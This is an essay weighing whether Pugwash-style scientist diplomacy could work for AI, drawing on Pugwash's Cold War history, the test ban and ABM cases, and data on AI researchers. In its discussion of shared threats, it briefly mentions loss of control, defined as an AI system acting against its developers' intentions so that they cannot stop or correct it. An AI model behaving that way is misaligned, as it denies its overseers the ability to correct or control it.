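# Can the Pugwash model of scientist diplomacy work for AI and biotechnology?

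## What Pugwash was and why people want one for AI

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private international meetings at which scientists discuss nuclear weapons and world security. The first met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, Canada, and they continue today. During the Cold War they brought Soviet and Western scientists together when their governments had few ways to talk to each other, and many accounts say they contributed to several arms control treaties. Since 2023, some scientists and policy writers have called for something similar for artificial intelligence (AI).

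In the Pugwash model, respected scientists from rival states meet privately as individuals, work on a danger they share, and take the results to their own governments.

### How a Pugwash meeting worked

The philosopher Bertrand Russell started the project on 9 July 1955, when he read out a manifesto in London. Its eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein, asked scientists to meet to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman born in Pugwash, paid for the first conference, though American participants later refused his money because his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had become a liability. In 1995 the conferences and their first secretary general, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their work to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics.

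Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Nova Scotia in 1957. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), a scholarly history of the early years, counts four Soviet scientists among them. The group had no settled plan for reaching governments and improvised one. That December, a five-member Continuing Committee that included Russell, Rotblat and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn took charge. It chose the place, programme and guests for each conference, often relying on personal recommendations for the guests. Pugwash had no formal membership, and an invitation one year did not guarantee one the next.

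A Pugwash conference usually lasted three to five days and looked much like an academic one. Delegates circulated papers beforehand and questioned each other in plenary sessions, and from 1961 working groups discussed particular problems in more detail. The sessions were closed, and nobody was to attribute remarks to individual speakers outside the room. The committee also set aside small private rooms for unplanned talks and organized banquets, concerts and walks on the beach for the spare hours, because much of the useful conversation happened outside the formal sessions.

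Rotblat described the participants as "representing nobody but ourselves". This was only partly true of the Soviet delegates, whose state picked people it considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Western delegates also kept their loyalties, and Kraft and Sachse found national posturing at every stage, worst during international crises. They call the idea of scientists who set politics aside a useful myth, because it gave people on both sides a reason to come and some goodwill to draw on when a meeting went badly.

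The same imbalance affected how results reached governments. Soviet members of the committee belonged to their country's scientific and political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat in Britain and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch in the United States were outsiders whom officials distrusted, so they relied on better-connected colleagues to pass ideas on. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista called this the "paradox of state strength", meaning that scientists in the closed system were less free to criticise but could reach their leaders more easily. After a 1960 conference in Moscow, the US and British governments took more interest, and people close to Western governments began to attend, including the future US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the British nuclear chief John Cockcroft.

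The usual explanation for why a minister would listen to a report from such a meeting is the standing of the participants, many of whom advised governments or had held office, or later would. The German physicist Klaus Gottstein repeats this explanation in a 2003 book chapter (Gottstein, in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*), and the encyclopedia article *Pugwash Conferences* gives it in nearly the same words. Gottstein's source is a leaflet that the Pugwash office issued in 1995. The explanation may well be right, but it is the organisation's account of itself, not an independent finding.

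### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify meetings of this kind by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments, such as the US–China dialogue on AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported the start of that dialogue in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* in September 2026, the month President Xi Jinping visited the White House. Two months later, Al-Sayed (2026) wrote in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the two presidents might next discuss a permanent channel for AI incidents. People often cite the US–Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 as a precedent for such a channel.

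Track II talks bring together people from rival countries who do not represent their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, said the dialogue is useful to officials because they have no time for a hundred hours of discussion on each question and can disown whatever comes of it. He did not claim to have better access than official negotiators, only better ideas. The host, Ryan Hass, who also takes part in the dialogue, called the Biden administration's only official AI meeting with China "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

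Track 1.5 meetings bring together outside experts and officials who attend unofficially. Pugwash's workshops on chemical and biological weapons fit this description, since official negotiators attend alongside scientists and people from industry. Pugwash now advertises both Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues. The label therefore depends more on who attends a particular meeting than on which organisation convenes it.

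These formats also differ in how much they publish. In the 1980s, the arms control committees of the US and Soviet academies of sciences met twice a year and reported back to both governments. According to Gottstein, the American committee's rule was no agreements, no joint declarations and no publicity. Pugwash also kept its discussions private, but it issued statements, such as the Vienna Declaration of 1958 on the arms race and the responsibilities of scientists.

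An epistemic community, a term the political scientist Peter Haas developed around 1992, is a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and its causes and whom governments consult on it. It is looser than a dialogue. The standard example is the specialists who worked out the idea of nuclear arms control. Emanuel Adler, who studied them, compared Pugwash to a switchboard through which such people made and kept connections. The comparison implies that both sides already had people worth connecting, which may not be true for a new dialogue on another subject.

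### Three proposals under one name

In *AI's Pugwash Moment* (July 2023), Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former head of policy planning at the US State Department, and Fadi Chehadé, a former head of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, called for a new Pugwash Movement devoted to AI. They wanted it to include philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians as well as scientists, from every continent. It would not need to invent a framework, because scores of initiatives already existed, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Its main work would be to connect the people behind these initiatives and ensure that the measures they agreed on were widely put into effect.

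Much of Slaughter and Chehadé's essay is about institutional design. One body would collect evidence of harm, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Another would need the power to make decisions and carry them out. A loose network of many hubs, modeled on the internet's self-governing bodies, would handle regulation. This is far broader than what happened in Nova Scotia, and closer to a coordinating office for world AI policy. Slaughter and Chehadé borrow the Pugwash name and its founders' moral authority, but they do not ask for closed sessions or rely on scientists to persuade their own governments in private.

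Nathan Gardels's 2024 version stays closer to the original. His *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western AI scientists have met since October 2023, as a similar exchange across a new divide. He argues that companies and national security establishments have taken over the development of AI, and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to push back. Gardels was not a neutral observer, since he edits *Noema*, which published the piece, and co-founded the magazine's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, which had just hosted the group in Venice. The scientists' disinterest is also harder to establish than he allows, because one of those he names, Ya-Qin Zhang, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

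In June 2026 two researchers at a US national laboratory, writing in their own names, made a third appeal to machine learning researchers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) is about armed forces building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, into weapons and command systems. Fujimoto and Benz worry most about verification, which is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would show whether a military AI system is going to escalate a conflict. They want AI researchers to develop such tests, study how adversaries can cooperate, and work out how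 people can keep control as they delegate more to machines.

Their paper mentions Pugwash once, near the end, as a famous example of a venue where scientists helped. The expert community they imagine would include military strategists and diplomats, and they suggest that AI models could participate too. For the venue, they also cite Bommasani (2025), who argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that a leading AI research conference should produce a scientific consensus for policymakers, modeled on the IPCC. Such a public assessment would be very different from Pugwash's off-the-record talks among invited guests.

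A foundation that agreed with all three proposals would still have to decide what to pay for. Slaughter and Chehadé want a large, inclusive organisation with links to regulators. Gardels wants a small circle of eminent people with a quiet place to meet. Fujimoto and Benz's plan would mostly fund laboratories. The first plan would fail if regulations still conflicted, the second if governments ignored the scientists' advice, and the third if it led to a treaty that nobody could check. Only Gardels' plan is recognisably the Pugwash model, so it is the one that the history of Pugwash can help to judge.

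Pugwash has meanwhile begun to work on AI, starting with its use in nuclear weapons, the field Pugwash knows. In July 2026 it gathered 20 specialists, some from industry, for a one-day consultation, described in Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*. They discussed AI in early-warning and command systems, and what AI governance can learn from arms control. Over the next three days Pugwash helped organise a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts near Rome. The meeting ended with a public call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations, according to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

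### What the nuclear comparison is good for

All these proposals rely on a wider habit of comparing AI to nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency gets the most attention of the institutions that writers propose to copy. Dialogues between scientists get very little, beyond a remark that expert communities can help where formal verification isn't feasible.

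The objections Hatz collected are consistent. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is hard to detect, and private firms do much of the work. Progress is fast and its direction is uncertain, and experts disagree about the risks in a way they did not after Hiroshima.

Hatz accepts these differences but thinks critics make too much of them, because much of the literature uses the nuclear analogy in ways that don't require a close match. The analogy provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry precisely. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 US plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance, and rivals would probably reject a one-sided AI plan for the same reason. Finally, the analogy makes radical ideas respectable, since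 serious people once proposed giving an international body control of atomic energy.

That defence covers anyone who cites Pugwash to argue that scientists should talk across a political divide. It does not cover someone who copies the closed sessions, individual invitations and private reports to governments and expects them to work again, because on Hatz's account copying a procedure is the one use that requires the two cases to be alike in the ways that matter.

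### Four conditions

Four circumstances of early Pugwash stand out because AI seems to lack them or have them only in part: a small expert community, weapons knowledge held by governments, two blocs, and one identifiable threat. Each could have helped Pugwash or been incidental, and a single case doesn't make clear which. Lucky timing is a serious rival explanation. Kraft and Sachse point out that the political thaw after Stalin's death in 1953 made a dialogue between scientists possible, and that official diplomacy was then doing badly. Gottstein notes that Pugwash became less visible when relations improved and other unofficial channels opened. The four conditions are therefore hypotheses, and it helps to say what should go wrong without each one.

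The small size of the expert community may have made it easier for Pugwash scientists to trust each other. Many of the founders were of similar age and had made their careers in physics in the 1930s, and some had known each other before the war. The committee could fill a conference by word of mouth, and by 1967 only about 430 scientists had ever attended one. If trust depended on this small size, organisers in a much larger field should struggle to decide whom to invite, and those they choose should struggle to speak for the rest. A large field is less of an obstacle if trust came from meeting the same people year after year.

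Because governments built nuclear weapons and held the knowledge behind them, a Pugwash scientist who convinced his own government would have convinced the only party able to act. Edelman contrasts this with AI, which no state monopolizes and which private companies developed with help from universities. When companies hold the knowledge, advising only governments may change little, and scientists who work for those companies may not be free to discuss what they know.

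When there were two blocs, an understanding between Washington and Moscow did much to settle a question. Other countries still mattered, though. Britain had its own bomb and its own seats on the Continuing Committee, scientists from 25 countries had taken part by 1962, and the split between Moscow and Beijing affected who came from China. The hypothesis is that two governments could carry out most of what the scientists recommended. If so, a dialogue on AI that leaves out a country able to build or spread dangerous systems should produce incomplete agreements.

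Pugwash's participants probably didn't have to argue about what they had come to discuss, because they shared one identifiable threat. By 1955 the hydrogen bomb existed, its tests were spreading fallout, and a communist and an anti-communist could sign the same description of the danger, even though they disagreed about nearly everything else, including whose fault it was. People who worry about AI may mean terrorists with a new pathogen, an accident between two armed forces, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. If a common threat was essential to Pugwash, a meeting that mixes these concerns would likely spend its time on definitions and never reach the technical work. But a group may need only one shared problem small enough to work on, and may be able to leave the larger disagreement alone.

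## How far Pugwash influenced governments

The four conditions matter to someone planning a new dialogue only if Pugwash changed what governments did. Its admirers say it did. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash Dialogue Across Divides* (2025), from a British network of peace groups, lists five agreements for which the conferences have received credit: the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Scholars have studied the 1963 test ban and the 1972 ABM Treaty most closely, so these two are the best cases for checking the claim.

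Pugwash's influence on governments is hard to check because its members worked in private. A minister who takes up a scientist's idea has little reason to say where it came from, and many government papers on nuclear weapons are still classified. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, distinguish direct influence on policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which officials make it. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence too.

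Four questions help to pin down a claim of direct influence, and together they make up the influence test:

- Did the participants work out the idea in the dialogue?
- Who carried it to government?
- Did the government adopt it?
- Would it have arrived without the dialogue?

A claim that fails one of these questions can still have value. For example, scientists may do a service by passing on an idea that other people invented. The last question is the hardest because it requires guessing how history might have gone otherwise. Usually the best one can do is look for other ways the idea could have spread.

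### Sealed boxes and the test ban

In the summer of 1958 US President Dwight Eisenhower, British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent scientists to Geneva to study how to detect a secret nuclear test. The meeting was official and had nothing to do with Pugwash. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, the experts examined air sampling, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. An explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground explosion shows up mainly as a tremor, and seismologists at the time often could not tell a small underground test from an earthquake. When American and Soviet experts met again in 1959, they disagreed even about the data.

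The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", and two months later it walked out of the three-power talks after 353 meetings.

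At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed a way around the problem, and their proposal became known as the "black box". The Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group that atomic scientists founded after the war, described the plan the following year. Unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment would stand in the main earthquake zones, and an international body or the other side would control the equipment and collect the data.

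A nearby station picks up a weak tremor much more clearly than one thousands of miles away. With better records from the sealed boxes, fewer tremors would look suspicious and the two sides would need fewer inspections. The seal would make it hard for the host country to alter the record, and no foreigners would have to live on Soviet soil. But a box could not prove that an unexplained tremor was a bomb, so somebody would still have to inspect the site. The US government therefore treated the boxes as a supplement to inspections, while the Soviet government hoped they would replace most inspections.

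The idea reached Khrushchev within months. In December 1962, shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, he wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year and automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory. Soviet participants had fairly direct access to Khrushchev, who also took a personal interest in Pugwash. The Soviet foreign ministry had at first preferred more reliably communist peace organisations, but Khrushchev overruled it after corresponding with the physicist Leo Szilard, as Matthew Evangelista recounts in his commentary in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020).

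In Washington, the obvious person to have passed on the idea was Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who had attended Pugwash conferences in 1958 and 1960. These links and the short interval make it likely that the idea reached both leaders from the meeting. It is less clear how much either man owed to Pugwash and how much to officials who had been working on seismic detection for four years. In mid-1962 Time reported that Wiesner himself favoured a different plan, with no listening posts on Soviet soil and reliance on distant instruments and inspections. The United States had just disclosed that it had detected a French underground test in the Sahara from more than 5,000 miles away.

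For a few weeks in early 1963 a complete test ban looked possible. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported during the talks that the Americans had lowered their demand from 10 or 12 inspections a year to 10 and then to 7, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than 3. Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, adds that Kennedy and Khrushchev both seemed to want an agreement but faced factions at home that resisted any compromise. So in August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned only the tests that each could monitor without entering the others' territory, those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and underground testing continued.

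The black box, Pugwash's best-known technical idea, does well on the first half of the influence test. Participants from both sides worked it out together, people with access could pass it on, and Khrushchev turned it into an official proposal. It does badly on the second half, because it was meant for a complete test ban, which failed, and the treaty that the three governments signed neither included nor needed black boxes. That treaty resembled an American plan of February 1960 to stop atmospheric tests first, which Moscow had refused.

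Governments also faced other pressures to agree a treaty. Evangelista thinks public outcry made them deal with radioactive fallout, since experts disagreed about how much harm it did. Another unofficial go-between, the American magazine editor Norman Cousins, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963.

Pugwash's remaining contribution was looser and came mostly through Wiesner. After the 1958 conference he told Eisenhower and the President's Science Advisory Committee that a test ban would not endanger American security. After the 1960 conference in Moscow he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. In 1987 he wrote that his Pugwash contacts had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". He was hardly a neutral witness, but he was in the White House at the time, and his claim that Soviet scientists gave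 him information he could not otherwise have had is fairly specific. The historian Paul Rubinson, in his chapter on the United States in Kraft and Sachse's volume, calls the period around the treaty the high point of Pugwash scientists' influence in Washington.

The scientists continued to discuss the matter after the treaty. According to Pugwash's October 1963 newsletter, 64 participants met at Dubrovnik soon afterwards, and one of their five working groups took up the problems of detection and the next steps. American seismometers eventually went into the Soviet Union in 1986, under an arrangement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation.

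### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

The argument that missile interceptors are dangerous, despite appearing harmless, is based on deterrence. In the 1960s, each superpower counted on being able to answer an attack with enough warheads to make the attack pointless.

Suppose a country believes that 100 of its warheads must get through. If its rival can intercept half of the warheads launched, the country must launch 200. If the rival can intercept four out of five, it must launch 500. In general, getting *N* warheads through a defence that stops a fraction *p* of them requires launching *N*/(1 − *p*). The country's planners don't know *p*, so they assume the defence works well and order more missiles than they probably need. The rival then sees a larger threat and orders more interceptors. A limited defence is also most useful to whoever strikes first, because it then faces only the missiles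 that survived the strike. In a crisis, this gives both sides a reason to strike first.

In 1964, American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues that missile defences could feed the arms race. Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on the subject at the Pugwash conference in India early that year. Scientists from the two countries also began to meet separately as the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) describes the group as a bilateral offshoot of Pugwash. The Soviet side was hard to convince. Its military had always put great weight on defending the homeland and was already building interceptors around Moscow.

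In June 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it because he thought defensive weapons protected people and that offensive weapons should be limited instead. Three years of talks among scientists had evidently not changed Soviet leaders' minds.

In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union changed its position and agreed to discuss limits on offensive and defensive missiles together. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

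Here the influence test gives nearly the opposite result to the one for the black box. The governments adopted the idea, and it became the treaty's whole purpose, but the participants had not developed it in the dialogue. American specialists had worked out their ideas about stable deterrence at home, in places such as an arms control seminar that Harvard and MIT ran around 1960. Wiesner, Henry Kissinger, the economist Thomas Schelling and the biochemist Paul Doty all attended it. The meetings with Soviet scientists conveyed an argument that was already worked out to people who had not heard it or had not believed it.

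The best evidence that American scientists' case against missile defence persuaded their Soviet colleagues comes from the Soviet side. In the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether American scientists had changed their view of missile defence. The letter, which Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* describes, gave American physicists much of the credit for winning over leading Soviet colleagues towards the end of the 1960s. The Americans had argued that missile defences were futile, because fairly simple countermeasures could defeat them, and counterproductive, because they would set off a race between defence and offence. The letter is stronger evidence of this influence than the Americans' own account would be, though it is weakened by having been written to Americans, well over a decade after the event.

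It is much less certain whether the Soviet government would have changed its position without the scientists. By 1968 it was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles and could negotiate as an equal. Missile defence was expensive, and the United States had announced in September 1967 that it would build its own system. Kosygin had also heard the argument from McNamara in person, so the scientists were no longer the only people making it. Evangelista himself lists parity between the two arsenals and the economic cost of the arms race among the factors that helped cooperation.

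The scientists may have mattered most by making the argument against missile defence believable. A Soviet leader had good reason to suspect a trick when an American defence secretary advised him to leave his cities undefended, but less reason when members of his own academy agreed. This is a guess, though it fits what happened later. After President Ronald Reagan announced his plan for a space-based defence in 1983, Soviet scientists themselves made the case at home, leading several studies that advised their government not to build one too. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* reports that they recommended much cheaper countermeasures instead.

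### The argument among scholars

Emanuel Adler's 1992 study, which compared Pugwash to a switchboard, fits the missile defence case well. Adler argues that an American community of experts worked out the idea of arms control, won over its own government, and then spread the idea to the Soviet Union. Kraft and Sachse, reviewing earlier research, note that Bernd Kubbig called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" in his 1996 study of the ABM Treaty. Both descriptions could be accurate even if the scientists invented nothing in the meetings.

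Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case for influence, drawing on Russian archives and interviews. It concludes that unofficial movements that worked across borders were at times crucial in steering Soviet policy towards moderate responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. In an admiring review, Abrams (2001) found the case strong and noted that Evangelista compares the movements' part in each decision with other explanations for it, as the fourth question of the influence test requires.

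Evangelista found a draft report from September 1972 to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences among the papers of the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov. The report says that governments later examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties, and it lists six agreements, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty. It is notable because Soviet scientists wrote it for Soviet readers and had no Western audience to flatter. But Millionshchikov was a leading figure in Soviet Pugwash, and he was telling the Academy, which backed Soviet participation, that fifteen years of conferences had been worthwhile.

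Many of the success stories have this weakness. Kraft and Sachse observe that participants and their biographers established the basic narrative of Pugwash, in which scientists bridged the Cold War divide. For example, Pugwash's July 1964 newsletter says there is "little doubt" that conference discussions inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations in 1962. The evidence is that the ideas discussed at Pugwash closely matched those at the official talks in Geneva, but they would have matched just as closely if the scientists had taken their ideas from the diplomats.

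Some participants thought it was a mistake to look for single successes. When an interviewer asked Ruth Adams, who had been involved from the beginning, about encounters that had influenced policy, she said this was the wrong way to put the question and talked instead about the whole period since 1957 (Adams, *Reflections 1957-2003*). She has a point, because the influence test suits a proposal with a date and an author but misses a slow change in what officials are willing to consider. However, a claim about slow change is very hard to disprove, and a funder who accepts it cannot tell whether a dialogue was useful or merely pleasant.

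Kraft and Sachse's volume puts more weight on what held Pugwash back. Fabian Lüscher's chapter describes how Soviet delegates had to convince Western colleagues that they thought for themselves and still had influence in Moscow, while repeating enough official policy to keep the Communist Party's support for the enterprise. Western scientists could not easily tell whether they were hearing a delegate's own view or official policy. During the Senate hearings on the test ban in 1963, conservative senators said that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner at the Moscow conference and had been planning new nuclear tests all along. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961, nine months after that conference, but the scientists may not have known that it would.

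Evangelista complains in his commentary that many of the volume's chapters contain curiously little about Pugwash's actual effect on war and peace. The complaint is fair, because evidence that governments watched, briefed and distrusted their scientists shows that influence was difficult but leaves open whether there was any. Evangelista also concedes ground to the sceptics by rejecting the label of epistemic community for Pugwash. Such a community needs an expert consensus that governments accept, and the experts were split on both test inspections and missile defence. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, both senior scientists in the wartime atomic bomb project, took opposite sides on each. The dispute is narrower than it first looks, since hardly anyone in it thinks that Pugwash either produced these treaties or was irrelevant to them.

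Klaus Gottstein, a former science attaché at the West German embassy in Washington, also takes a middle position. In *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, Gottstein and Matz (2007) say that Pugwash played "useful background roles" in helping to prepare five treaties, including the test ban and ABM treaties. They find it hard to say whether the more recent meetings have affected government decisions. Their modest wording is persuasive, although part of the passage again follows Pugwash's own leaflet.

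Gottstein and Matz argue that politicians mostly welcome advice that agrees with what they already plan to do. They say governments may also ignore scientists' advice because it arrives at the wrong moment, goes to the wrong office, or overlooks something a politician must consider, such as the next election. They recommend that scientists set out the options, with the costs and risks of each, and leave the choice to the politicians.

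### Scientists who were also advisers

The clearest pattern in both cases is that ideas reached governments when a participant already had influence there. In 1958 Wiesner returned from a Pugwash conference and reported at once to President Eisenhower and his science committee, of which Wiesner was a member. In March 1960 Eugene Rabinowitch, who chaired the American Pugwash group, visited Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, and gave what Kistiakowsky called a "hard sell" of the conferences. Kistiakowsky told him he was not at all sure of their value. Rabinowitch had done far more than Wiesner to build Pugwash, but he approached the White House as an outside advocate.

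The advisers on the science committee argued in cool technical terms that arms control would make the United States safer. Linus Pauling, a chemist who attended four Pugwash conferences, preferred petitions and lawsuits, and he had much less access to officials. Evangelista notes that American scientists, unlike their Soviet colleagues, had to compete with other groups for access. They could lose it whenever the president changed.

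Pugwash lost the president's public endorsement under Lyndon Johnson. Kennedy had sent greetings to the conferences, but Johnson did so only once, early in 1964. That September the American scientists Jerome Wiesner and Paul Doty cabled from the conference at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, asking for another. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that Pugwash could survive without the "banality" of a repeated official blessing. A State Department official had warned Bundy in a handwritten note that a greeting might hurt Johnson in an election year.

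The fear went back to a 1961 report by Senator Thomas Dodd's subcommittee, which portrayed American Pugwash participants as dupes of the Soviets. Rubinson finds that the report did little harm under Kennedy. Johnson took such attacks more seriously, and said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd ever called him soft on communism. He also thought scientists belonged in domestic policy. His own science committee lost influence along with Pugwash, which closed the route by which Wiesner's reports had reached a president.

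Pugwash's public statements made its relations with the American government worse. At Karlovy Vary it announced that one of its working groups unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior specialist on the Soviet Union, wrote to the physicist Bernard Feld, then chair of the American group, that the conference amounted to a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policy. Feld thought this unfair. American participants tended to see such statements as a small concession to keep the Soviets involved, or as an achievement the Soviets could take home.

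The consequences were more serious than they had expected. The physicist Alvin Weinberg warned Feld that Pugwash was most useful as a sounding board for ideas that the State Department was discussing but had not yet adopted, and that losing the department's interest would be a serious blow. At the next conference, in Venice in 1965, Feld took a more "establishment" line because he felt that Washington was treating the meeting as a test. Thompson complained about the Venice statements as well. As the war in Vietnam grew, Pugwash criticised it openly, and many of the scientists who wanted arms control were now trying to stop the president's war effort.

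The State Department never fully cut the connection. British officials learned in 1965 that it "discreetly" briefed the Americans who went to the conferences but sent no official representative, so that it could disown a conference that proved unsatisfactory. Bundy did not object to scientific contact with the Soviet Union in itself. In 1966 he helped to announce the plan that led to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a joint East–West research centre in Austria. Its negotiators carefully avoided any association with Pugwash.

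The missile defence argument was still spreading among Soviet scientists during Johnson's presidency, probably because its progress did not depend on access to the White House. McNamara already accepted the argument, and the people still to be convinced were in Moscow, where the Soviet participants kept their access. Much of the work also took place in the bilateral study group, whose American side Doty led. The group met quietly and did not have to agree on a public statement about Vietnam.

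## Choosing participants from a large field

The physicists who argued about missile defence in the 1960s belonged to an elite that had formed thirty years earlier. Between the wars, ambitious young nuclear physicists tried to spend time in Cambridge, Göttingen, Copenhagen or Paris, where many of them met. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, the Soviet physicist on Pugwash's Continuing Committee, had worked in Marie Curie's laboratory in Paris. Zhou Peiyuan, who came from Beijing to the 1957 meeting in Nova Scotia, had a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, another of the meeting's 22 participants, had worked in the Soviet Union for several years in the 1930s.

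The 22 participants drew their authority largely from the war. At least five of them, including Joseph Rotblat, Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch, had worked on the atomic bomb, so officials could not easily dismiss them as uninformed. Three of the others already had Nobel Prizes, and after Hiroshima the public listened to physicists on questions of war and peace.

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, but Pugwash drew on only a small group at the top. The size of the AI field therefore matters less than whether it has a similar group, whether its members in the United States know those in China, and whether they have any say in what companies build.

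### Who works in AI, and where

The field of AI has grown too fast for most researchers to know each other. The largest AI conference, NeurIPS (2025), had about 26,382 registrants in 2025, up from 1,354 in 2010. Another large conference, ICML (2026), sold out its general registration for the first time in July 2026. On opening day it had 20,456 people in Seoul and another 2,333 online. The total the year before was just over 8,000. NeurIPS (2026) opens on 6 December in Sydney, with satellite conferences in Atlanta and Paris, so even attendees will not all meet.

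The organiser of an AI meeting who looked for participants by word of mouth, as Pugwash's committee did, would reach only a small part of the field. The older generation is an exception, because people who went to NeurIPS in the early 2010s, when it drew fewer than 2,000 attendees, had a fair chance of getting to know one another. Some of them now run laboratories.

Conference papers are the usual way to identify leading researchers. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports a Carnegie China study that traced the careers of more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. It found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. Three years earlier the United States had led by 46% to 27%. The Economist sampled 600 papers from the same conference separately and got a similar result, with 37% in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones.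 Peking University and Tsinghua University now employ the most authors in the Carnegie China study, in which Google ranked first in 2022.

Counting models instead of papers gives a very different result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one on their own, and most of the rest were collaborations between the two.

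AI researchers also publish less and patent more after they move to industry, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which followed 42,000 of them through US employment records over two decades. The top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. An organiser who picks participants by their publications will therefore find plenty of professors but miss many of the people who know the most capable systems best.

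### Ties between American and Chinese researchers

Many researchers on the two sides trained in the same places, and many of them are now in the United States. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up 100 researchers who had a first degree from China and were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions. Of these, 41 worked in companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Only ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, but they included Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers.

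American laboratories therefore employ many people who studied alongside their Chinese counterparts and speak their language. In The Economist's sample, about 35% of researchers at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one. American Pugwash had only a few people with a comparable background, such as the Russian-born Rabinowitch. The Chinese-trained researchers would make good go-betweens, but they also attract the most suspicion. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

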